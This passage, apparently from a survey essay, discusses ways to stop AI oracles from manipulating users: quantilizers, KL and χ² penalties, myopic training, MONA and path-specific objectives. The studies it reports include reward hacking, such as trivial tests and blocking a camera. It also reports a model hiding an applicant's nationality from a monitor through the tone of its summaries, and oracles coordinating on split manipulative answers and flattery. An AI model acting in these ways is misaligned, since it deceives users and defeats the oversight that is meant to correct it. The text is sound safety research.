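A short list reduces the risk of manipulation even before anyone inspects it. If 1 in 10,000 possible answers is manipulative, as in the earlier example, a list of 32 answers picked at random contains a manipulative one about 0.3% of the time. A person can also read all 32 answers in a few minutes.

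People read every answer this oracle gives, and it earns its reward afterwards according to what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of picking the company whose shares will do best over the next week. If r(o) is the rank of the chosen company, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list. With five companies, picking the best earns 1, picking the second-best earns 0.75 and picking the worst earns 0.

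Because nothing has to be hidden, a human can mark the answers, so this oracle can handle questions that the counterfactual oracle can't. In the funding example, the funder supports the team that the oracle names and another team chosen at random. The oracle earns its reward if the funder thinks, a year later, that the named team did better. But the score then depends on the funder's opinion, so premise 2 is true again. Even when it can only choose from a short list, the oracle may name the team that is best at impressing funders instead of the one that does the best research.

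Limiting answers to a short list also doesn't stop them from being self-fulfilling. If someone asks a trusted oracle whether a bank will fail, a "yes" could start a run on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They define this by adding a blank answer to the list, which stands for saying nothing. A question qualifies if the answer that would be best after the oracle says nothing is also the best one to give when people will read it.

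Suppose three companies' shares will rise by 3%, 2% and 1% if the oracle says nothing, and that naming a company adds half a percentage point to its rise. Naming the leading company earns the top reward, while naming the runner-up lifts it only to 2.5%, which leaves it in second place, so this question qualifies. If naming a company adds five points instead, whichever one the oracle names will come first. All three answers then earn the top reward, and the oracle decides the result instead of predicting it.

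To tell these cases apart, the user has to know in advance roughly how strongly people will respond. This is easy for tomorrow's weather, which doesn't respond to forecasts, and hard for share prices.

### Safe parts that combine into an unsafe whole

Suppose the users are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, which allows 2⁵ = 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so specifying one takes ten bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five.

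This is safe if the users can check the first half by itself. For example, a water company might be looking for a leak in one of 1,024 sections of pipe, 32 in each of 32 districts. One oracle names a district. Engineers measure whether that district is losing water, give the oracle its reward and shut it down before they ask another oracle which section is leaking. Neither oracle can get any reward from the effect of the combined answer.

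Now suppose the 1,024 options are chemical compounds numbered arbitrarily, so that half of a compound's number means nothing without the other half. The users can't reward either oracle until they have read both halves. They have inspected the 32 short messages, but nobody has inspected the 1,024 possible pairs, one of which may be e. The table gives one oracle's reward for each combination, using invented figures.

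| This oracle gives | Other oracle gives its half of the correct answer | Other oracle gives its half of e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its half of the correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Its half of e | 0 | 10 |

If both oracles answer correctly, neither gains by changing its answer alone. The same is true if both give their half of e, but then each gets ten times the reward. Two copies of the same system might arrive at e without communicating, because each could expect the other to reason as it does.

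A single oracle can combine answers in the same way if its reward covers several questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can encode any one of 1,048,576 messages, and a thousand can spell out 125 characters of text in an eight-bit code. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the oracle's reward depend only on the current question and be settled before the next question. The oracle then gains nothing by giving part of a longer message unless that part is also the best answer to the current question.

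In a comment on *Oracle paper*, a reader objected that this simply assumes the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that designers choose the reward, so they can make it end with each question. That is true of the reward, but a company that chooses between versions of the AI by their total score over many questions could still select for one that spreads a message across its answers.

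## Oracles that accept good answers instead of seeking the best

Designers could limit how hard an oracle searches for a high score while leaving every answer available, rather than restricting it to a short list. The score may still depend on the user's reaction, and the highest-scoring answer may still be manipulative, but the oracle becomes less likely to give that answer. This weakens premise 1, that some process selects the answers for a high score.

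### Satisficing

The simplest limit is satisficing, which means accepting any answer whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose the café owner's oracle accepts any answer with a total of at least 11. The frank answer scores 12 and the flattering one 13, so both qualify, and an oracle that stops at the first acceptable answer might give either. If the oracle can't predict her rating exactly and picks the answer most likely to reach 11, it gives the flattering one because that answer has more margin for error.

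A threshold changes the oracle's incentives. A commenter on *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores. If every extra point earns money, all teachers have a reason to coach pupils for the test. If teachers only have to reach a pass mark, good ones who care about real learning can teach normally, and only weak ones have to coach. Similarly, an oracle gains nothing from flattery when an honest answer already passes. It still has a reason to flatter when the truth is unwelcome, which is often when the user most needs to hear it.

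Satisficing also permits extreme ways of reaching the threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) notes that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold. An oracle could do this by advising its user to run a maximising program.

### Quantilizers and their bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise rule in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the answers in its base distribution by score and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. If the base distribution gives answer a with probability D(a), the quantilizer gives it with probability

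Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and Q(a) = 0 otherwise.

An answer that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q. So no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.

Now let h(a) be the harm that answer a does, which is zero or more. Summing over all answers, the quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)h(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

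The last expression is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. With q at 10%, the oracle's answers are on average at most 10 times as harmful as unselected ones, and with q at 1%, at most 100 times. The proof doesn't depend on how answers are scored, so it holds even if the score rewards manipulation. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on every answer achieves a higher expected score.

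In the earlier example, 1 answer in 10,000 was manipulative and outscored every honest one. A quantilizer with q at 1% gives a manipulative answer at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of the time. If the oracle generates 100,000 answers, about ten will be manipulative. The highest-scoring answer is almost certainly one of those ten, but an answer picked at random from the top 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of being one.

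Generating fewer candidates gives similar protection. Choosing the best of 100 makes any particular answer at most 100 times as likely, so it also carries a risk of about 1%. At that level of risk, the quantilizer's answer scores higher than 99.5% of the base distribution on average, slightly better than the 99.0% for the best of 100.

The risk builds up over many questions. If an oracle with a 1% risk per answer handles 1,000 independent questions, the chance of at least one manipulative answer is

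1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%.

No choice of q makes 1,000 answers safe here, because even 1,000 answers drawn without selection would have a 9.5% chance of including a manipulative one. The oracle could instead rank sets of 1,000 answers and pick one set at random from the better half. That would keep the total risk below 19%, but it would hardly improve the individual answers, because it applies just one bit of selection to the whole set. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

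The guarantee also assumes that answers can't have very large benefits that the score leaves out. Carey shows that if unscored effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, the only method with any guarantee is to sample answers from the base distribution unchanged. A quantilizer never gives an answer that scores below its cut-off, and one of those answers might be the unpopular warning that saves the café.

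Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed rewards. In a pinball game, for example, a program could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely, which the designers didn't want. On all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human play did better by the designers' true standard than programs trained to maximise the flawed reward. But on two of them, including pinball, they did somewhat worse than a program that just imitated the human players, so selecting for the flawed reward hadn't helped.

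### What the base distribution should be

How much protection the bound gives depends on the base distribution. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. MIRI gives the example of a system that could lower cancer rates by making more people die of something else. Humans would almost never propose that, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it.

Manipulation is different because people do it every day. A model that imitates ordinary text learns from advertisements, propaganda and office politics as well as textbooks. If 1% of its answers flatter the reader and flattery raises an answer's score, the entire top 1% may consist of flattery. The bound on the risk is then 100%.

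Designers could use as the base answers written by careful experts and vetted by other people. This would reduce the share of manipulative answers but leave fewer examples to learn from, and the vetting would miss manipulation that the reviewers didn't recognise. A commercial chatbot would be a convenient base, but a risky one if its developers had trained it on users' ratings, because many of its answers could then be manipulative before the quantilizer selected any.

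### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

Developers already limit optimisation in a related way when they train language models. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reinforcement learning from human feedback typically maximises

E[r(a)] − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a reference model, often the same model before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's answers have drifted from π₀'s. It is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the answers π gives, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The weight β sets the penalty for each nat of drift.

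The best policy under this penalty makes each answer's probability proportional to

π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β).

Suppose again that 1 answer in 10,000 is manipulative, and that each manipulative answer earns three points more than every honest one.

| Penalty weight β | Increase in the odds of manipulation | Chance of a manipulative answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 times | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 403 times | 3.9% |
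| 0.3 | 22,026 times | 69% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 million times | 99.7% |

A quantilizer directly caps how much optimisation can increase the probability of a manipulative answer. Under a KL penalty, that increase grows exponentially with the extra reward from manipulation, so a developer who underestimates this reward may set the penalty far too low.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found another weakness in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Instead of penalising drift from the original model, they set a fixed limit on the total. With a limit of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward every time. An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations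 89% of the time. A limit of 10 nats produced a milder version of the same behaviour.

Most of the drift from the reference model came from the first few silences. After those, the reference model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing it added nearly no drift. A limit on average drift per word can therefore miss a lasting change of behaviour, especially in a long conversation. For comparison, making a 1-in-10,000 answer certain adds only 9.2 nats of drift.

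Cohen and colleagues attribute the result to how predictive models handle uncertainty. A model that predicts what people will say has to give some probability to things they would never say, because it can't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then raise that probability. For an idealised predictor, they prove that in any new situation that is simple to describe, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the predictor.

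The proposed remedy is a pessimistic reference model. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each answer the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the system asks a human for help instead. Nobody yet knows how to do this efficiently at scale. The method would block answers that careful people would never write, but it would still allow flattery, which they sometimes write.

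### Stronger penalties for rare answers

Other researchers measure drift with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL does. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines it so that making a 1-in-10,000 answer certain counts as a drift of about 5,000, compared with 9.2 under KL. An oracle with this penalty is close to a quantilizer, because no answer's probability can increase by more than a factor of roughly the reward's range divided by β.

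Huang and colleagues apply this penalty when the oracle answers, and prove that beyond a certain point, generating more candidates can't lower true quality below a fixed level. Plain best-of-n has no such lower bound. Its only setting is the number of candidates, which must be large enough to include a good answer and small enough to avoid the scoring model's mistakes.

The experiments compared the two methods using up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. On school mathematics problems, with the smallest of four scoring models, best-of-n lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest scoring model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. So the χ² method helped most when the scores were poor and did only slightly worse than best-of-n when they were good. However, many of the differences were within the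 margin of error, and these figures used the penalty weight that worked best in each case.

The same idea works in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that in several test environments, χ² penalties often led to higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to how heavily they were weighted.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise a model when a small change to its internal values would sharply change its expected reward. This doesn't require measuring drift. They reason that false rewards often sit on narrow peaks, such as an odd format that confuses an AI judge. The method beat the KL penalty across their experiments and stopped a model from exploiting its judge on mathematics problems. But they don't show that it prevents a model from settling in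 a broad region where the reward is wrong. Flattery may well be such a region, since many different compliments please the same person.

### Softened selection and early stopping

Soft best-of-n, a gentler version of best-of-n selection, generates n candidates and picks one at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its score. If λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be picked. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With very many candidates, soft best-of-n gives nearly the same results as a KL penalty with β = 1/λ, so the risks in the table above apply to it too.

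In the experiment by Khalaf and colleagues, the gentler rule, soft best-of-n, beat ordinary best-of-n. They chose λ with an algorithm called HedgeTune. Under their assumptions, true quality has at most one peak as selection gets stronger, and HedgeTune finds that peak. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. For many tasks, an expensive, more accurate judge can supply the true scores, but for manipulation, the judge must be one that can't be manipulated in the same way.

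Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested soft selection on simulated robots in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026). A program generated 75 possible movements at each step and scored them by simulating their results. The researchers deliberately put errors into that simulation. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8% of attempts and broke a safety rule in 10.3%.

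| Error in the simulation | Safe completion, best of 75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Safety violations, best of 75 | Safety violations, soft selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Object positions are noisy | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each row uses a different value of λ, chosen after the results were known, and no single value was best throughout. Khattar and colleagues call the benefit modest. Softening the selection did not reduce quality at these settings, but very soft selection lost most of the gain from having 75 candidates.

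They also tried rejecting every movement that the simulation predicted would be unsafe. With the noisy simulation, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates, because a larger search found more unsafe movements that the simulation predicted would be safe. An oracle that screened its answers with a flawed test for manipulation would have the same problem.

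Early stopping limits training instead, by halting it when true quality seems about to fall, even if the reward is still rising. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward exploitation to choose when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. The stopped model won more comparisons than one trained with a KL penalty, which had restricted what that model could learn. *EvalStop* (2026) relies on separate performance tests and wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, but all of those runs were simulations.

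Early stopping needs a warning signal that doesn't share the reward's flaw. If people's approval is both the reward and the test, manipulation raises both, so training continues. This can easily happen, as when OpenAI approved the flattering GPT-4o update partly because users reacted well to it.

### Aiming at a target

SatisfIA, a research project by Heitzig and colleagues, aims to avoid maximising altogether. Its "aspiration-based" agents try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. Satisficing agents, by contrast, accept any result above a threshold, including the maximum.

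In one of the project's examples, an agent can buy either three or six apples at a market. If its target is five apples on average, it can buy six with probability two-thirds and three with probability one-third. An agent with a correct model of the world can meet a target on average if and only if the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. It can meet any such target by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between the plan with the lowest expected total and the plan with the highest.

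Giving an agent a target instead of a quantity to maximise isn't safe in itself. An agent asked to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet that target on average by randomising between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. The project's algorithm therefore chooses two less extreme actions at each step, one expected to fall short of the target and one expected to exceed it, and randomises between them. It then adjusts the next step's target based on the result.

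With a target of 12, the café owner's oracle could give the frank answer every time. It could also give the flattering answer two-thirds of the time and the vague one, which scores 10, the rest of the time, because (2/3) × 13 + (1/3) × 10 = 12. Choosing between these policies requires another rule. Choosing the policy with the least variable score would lead to the frank answer, but only because that answer happens to score exactly 12. With a target of 13, the oracle would always flatter her.

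Many policies can usually meet a given target, so designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them. SatisfIA suggests general criteria, such as limiting how much the agent changes its environment or how novel its behaviour is. Neither would reliably catch flattery, which changes the environment little and isn't novel. The design also requires programmers to write the decision procedure explicitly, which rules out a single large neural network that has learned how to answer.

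### What a weaker search gives up

The cap on the probability of harmful answers also applies to excellent ones. Suppose only one in a million answers in the base distribution describes a drug that works. A quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving such an answer on each attempt, whereas an unrestricted search with an accurate score could find one nearly every time. Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping a system close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

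This matters less for questions where the score doesn't depend on the reader, such as whether a proof is correct. An oracle could search as hard as possible for the proof and use a weaker search when choosing how to explain it. But users most want better answers than people can give when they ask for advice on running a business or a country, and those answers are hard to score without relying on someone's reaction.

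Competition also encourages developers to make oracles search harder for the best answer. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent training recipes, including those for the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, omit the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve results. That is sensible for mathematics, but it shows that developers drop such limits when they seem to reduce performance. Users can't see what limit an oracle applies, and a company that quietly relaxed it might get better ratings at first.

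Users can weaken the limit on optimisation themselves. Someone who asks for ten answers to a question and keeps the most appealing one adds 3.3 bits of selection. If each answer has a 1% risk of being manipulative, the one they keep can have a risk of nearly 10%.

A limit applied at answer time doesn't stop training from selecting for manipulative answers. If training on ratings has raised the share of manipulative answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a quantilizer with q at 1% could now give a manipulative answer every time. A KL penalty applies during training, but it only penalises drift from the reference model, which may itself have faults. Building a quantilizer into training is harder. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant said that how to train one is an open problem.

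### How strong the limit should be

Even a designer who wants a limit has to decide where to put it. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the unscored harm in the base distribution averages k points per answer. The average score in the top fraction q is 10 − 5q, so a quantilizer guarantees an average true value of at least

10 − 5q − k/q.

The table shows this guarantee, assuming each manipulative answer does 500 points of harm. Then k is 0.05 if 1 answer in 10,000 is manipulative and 0.5 if 1 in 1,000 is.

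| q | Guarantee if 1 in 10,000 is manipulative | Guarantee if 1 in 1,000 is manipulative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (no selection) | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| 30% | 8.33 | 6.83 |
| 10% | 9.00 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 4.95 | −40.05 |

If manipulation is rare, q should be about 10%. If manipulation is ten times as common, a q of 10% guarantees no better a result than unselected answers do, and q should be about 30%. These figures assume the worst case, and the average result could be much better.

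Penalty weights raise the same difficulty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a rule that sets the weight of a χ² penalty at σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward. The weight is 0.44σ when r is 0.9 and 0.14σ when r is 0.99. But someone has to estimate r from ordinary answers, and manipulation may be very rare among them.

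A developer might read 1,000 random answers and find no manipulation. That would happen 90% of the time if 1 answer in 10,000 were manipulative, and 37% of the time if 1 in 1,000 were. To tell the two cases apart reliably, the developer would need many thousands of answers and reviewers who can recognise manipulation.

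## Removing the user's reaction from the training signal

Weakening the search makes an oracle less likely to find a manipulative answer, but such an answer still gets a high score. Other methods leave the search at full strength and try to stop manipulation from raising the score. Most of them target premise 2, that the score depends on how the user reacts.

In the café example, the oracle's answer changes what the owner believes, her beliefs affect what she does, and what she does affects the score:

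answer → user's beliefs → user's action → score.

Manipulation can raise the system's score only if an answer affects the user and the user's reaction affects the score. One method erases some answers before anyone reads them and scores only those, so no scored answer can influence the user. Myopic training ignores whatever the user does after the immediate reward. Path-specific objectives let answers influence the user, but compute the score as if the answer had not changed certain parts of the user's mind. Restricting the user model also leaves this influence in place, but tries to stop the system from predicting how an answer will change the user's beliefs.

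### What myopic training removes

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a sum of present and future rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so each output earns only its immediate reward, r₀. An oracle trained this way gains nothing from making a user dependent on it, or from steering people towards easier questions next week. It still gains from flattery if the user rates the answer on the spot.

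Myopia can even create an incentive to mislead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today, but disappointed readers trust the site less and click less in future. A recommender that counts only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that also counts later clicks avoids it. However, a longer horizon also gives slow forms of influence time to work and be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

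### How selection among learners restores the incentive

A training method can be myopic at every step and still be part of a larger process that isn't. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning its users' tastes, or by changing the users until they are easier to predict. An incentive is "hidden" if the learner doesn't act on it. The researchers built two very small tests to find out which training methods keep the incentive to cause such shifts hidden.

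In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero next time. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all the error on the other number in the next round. A learner fails the test if it increases its error now to reduce it later.

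The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Unusually, defection is the desired behaviour here, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve later circumstances, much as an oracle might accept a poor rating today to make its user easier to please next month.

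Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still used a myopic method and the scoring stayed the same, but the learners often failed when populations were large and selection was frequent. The outer loop compared rewards that depended partly on earlier moves, so it favoured learners whose moves had raised their own later rewards.

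This happened even when selection took place after every round and used only that round's reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. In the paper's example, one of five cooperating learners switches to defection, earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy also earns 0.5, but the original now plays against its own earlier defection, earns −0.5 and comes last. The outer loop replaces it with the copy, and the three cooperators survive. Defection earns more than cooperation only in the first round after a switch, so it never takes over.

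A correlation of this kind can also mislead a single learner. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs even with γ set to zero. This happened only when the researchers gave it a particular starting history.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between separate copies of the environment, so a learner that improves its copy soon leaves and its successor collects the reward. This reduced failures to close to the level seen without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning runs settled on cooperation. However, with only ten learners and selection after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

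Context swapping did not work in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict clicks, while the outer loop copied the most accurate ones. This selection improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Among networks with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection had changed their users more than equally accurate networks trained without it. Swapping probably failed because the groups of users became so different that a network that suited one group didn't suit the next.

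The researchers programmed these users to change, so the simulation can't show how much a real recommender would change people. The tests do show that making each training step myopic isn't enough. A company that keeps whichever version of its oracle retains the most subscribers is running its own outer loop. It could imitate context swapping by assigning every user to a different version each day, so that a version rarely serves the users it has changed. But then it couldn't tell which version retains subscribers, which may be what it wants to know. Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the effects of predictions out of every stage of selection.

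### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

A purely myopic system has no reason to take a step that pays off only later. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a human or automated overseer to supply the missing foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what actually follows. Later rewards never count towards an earlier step, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning.

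The experiments used the same reward rules for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

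Another experiment is closer to an oracle's situation, because the model's text had to influence a later reader. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality.

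Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. The summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the one for an English applicant with the same figures included a warning that she had very little disposable income. The monitor detected almost nothing. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's decisions became much less accurate, which showed that it had been using the hidden nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing it made no difference.

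The third experiment used a small grid on which a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so a program that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the data released with the original study. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to cheating in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

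These benefits disappear if the approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the copy's score as the approval. The writer soon learned wording that conveyed the nationality to the copy and steered its decision, even though the copy never changed and the writer received no reward for later steps. An oracle scored on what its user does next is in much the same position.

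### Whether a single answer can still manipulate the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive at any step to control later rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the reward and approval for the current step. It can therefore gain by making a human rater think that the step will turn out well. The researchers say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because sycophancy needs only one step.

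An oracle that answers one question takes only one step, so MONA changes nothing if the café owner provides the approval herself. The flattering answer still scores higher than the frank one.

Developers could have someone other than the user approve the answers, such as a panel of accountants. The accountants would care little about praise for her café and would probably notice the missing rents. The score would then depend on the panel's reaction instead of hers, so the oracle would gain from whatever impresses accountants, including confident forecasts that they can't check. This is still an improvement if the panel is harder to mislead than she is, has more time, and reveals nothing about itself to the oracle.

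The paper recommends keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. An oracle could submit a long argument one claim at a time, and it would then gain nothing by using one claim to prepare the reader for a later one. But checking each claim separately wouldn't reveal an omission, such as the rents missing from the flattering answer.

Getting help with the approval carries risks too. If the system explains why its step is a good idea, it has another chance to mislead the overseer. The overseer could also run a prediction market on how each loan decision will turn out, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and use it to place their bets. The overseer would then see a high price and approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

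MONA also gives up some performance, because it rewards only plans whose value an overseer can recognise in advance. It would be unlikely to teach a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

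Expert approval is also expensive, so developers would probably train a program to provide it. When Heath tried this on the camera task, the best version never cheated but did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it may have learned too little to cheat. The result therefore doesn't settle whether automated approval can be both safe and useful.

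### Scoring answers against an undisturbed user

Another approach still includes the user in the score, but as they would have been without the system's influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and deliberate influence could easily harm it, as with a person's political beliefs.

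Let z(a) be the user's preferences after answer a. An ordinary objective scores the answer by U(a, z(a)), so changing the preferences can raise the score. A path-specific objective uses

U(a, z(ā)),

where ā is a default answer, or no answer at all. The oracle can still score well by suiting the user, but gains nothing by turning the user into someone easier to suit.

Suppose a reader's enjoyment of careful reporting is 6 out of 10 and her enjoyment of angry commentary is 5, but a month of reading commentary would raise her enjoyment of it to 9. An oracle scored on her enjoyment at the end of the month would recommend commentary. If the score instead used the tastes she would have had without the oracle's recommendations, it would recommend careful reporting, because she would enjoy that at 6 and commentary at only 5.

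In the paper's example, a program is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary objective gives the program 10 points if it pushes the person into the river and takes that path, and 1 point if it goes the long way. A path-specific objective computes the score as if the person were still on the path, so the program has no reason to push and goes the long way. The program still responds to what has happened, so if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

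Removing a system's incentive to cause harm doesn't always prevent the harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested three versions of their method in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues. All three slowed the change in users' interests and kept accuracy about the same. None stopped the change, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and even random recommendations altered their interests. The method keeps people safe only if their minds are "stable", meaning that unintended influence rarely harms them. If the articles someone finds most interesting would also radicalise them, an accurate recommender can radicalise them even if it gains nothing by doing so.

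To compute the score, designers must decide which parts of a user's mind are delicate, measure them at least partly, and know how they interact with everything else. They must then estimate the score in a situation that never occurs, where the user receives answer a but has the preferences that ā would have produced. Experiments alone can't determine this score for effects over more than one time step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They might simulate a default behaviour they trust, use a rule for how preferences normally develop, or assume preferences stay the same.

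Oracles pose a further difficulty because informing people means changing their beliefs. If every belief counts as delicate and the default is silence, an oracle that tells a driver "the bridge is closed" gets no credit for the driver learning this. An oracle scored only through its effect on the driver's beliefs would then have no reason to prefer this answer to gibberish. Designers would have to protect preferences while leaving factual beliefs open to change, but advice often affects both.

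### Which version of the user should count

Choosing a default is a moral decision as well as a technical one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system whose users' preferences can change, and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or restrict the system too much.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but would come to want. If the score follows his satisfaction at each moment, the system loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one, so converting him produces a net gain from the third exposure onwards. Scoring everything by his initial preferences prevents this. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system meets him, the same rule gives it a reason to keep him that way, and to persuade him again if he changes his mind.

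Judging outcomes by a user's initial preferences can even reward a system for changing those preferences. For example, a user named Derek might want above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that judges outcomes by his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Path-specific objectives can instead use the preferences a person would have developed without the system. This lets people change their minds, but it doesn't help Derek, whose ambition would have stayed the same. This approach also gives a tutor no credit for teaching a student to enjoy mathematics if the student wouldn't have enjoyed it otherwise. It can also be unclear what would have happened without the oracle. The café owner might have asked a friend, an accountant or another chatbot, and each would have influenced her differently.

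The most cautious of the eight methods allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard. The choice of default may matter little for an oracle that answers an occasional factual question, but for an assistant that someone consults every day for years, it could determine which changes in that person the designers treat as legitimate.

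Krueger and colleagues usually prefer a system with no reason to change people's preferences to one with a reason to preserve them, because the second would also discourage changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

### Limiting what the system knows about people

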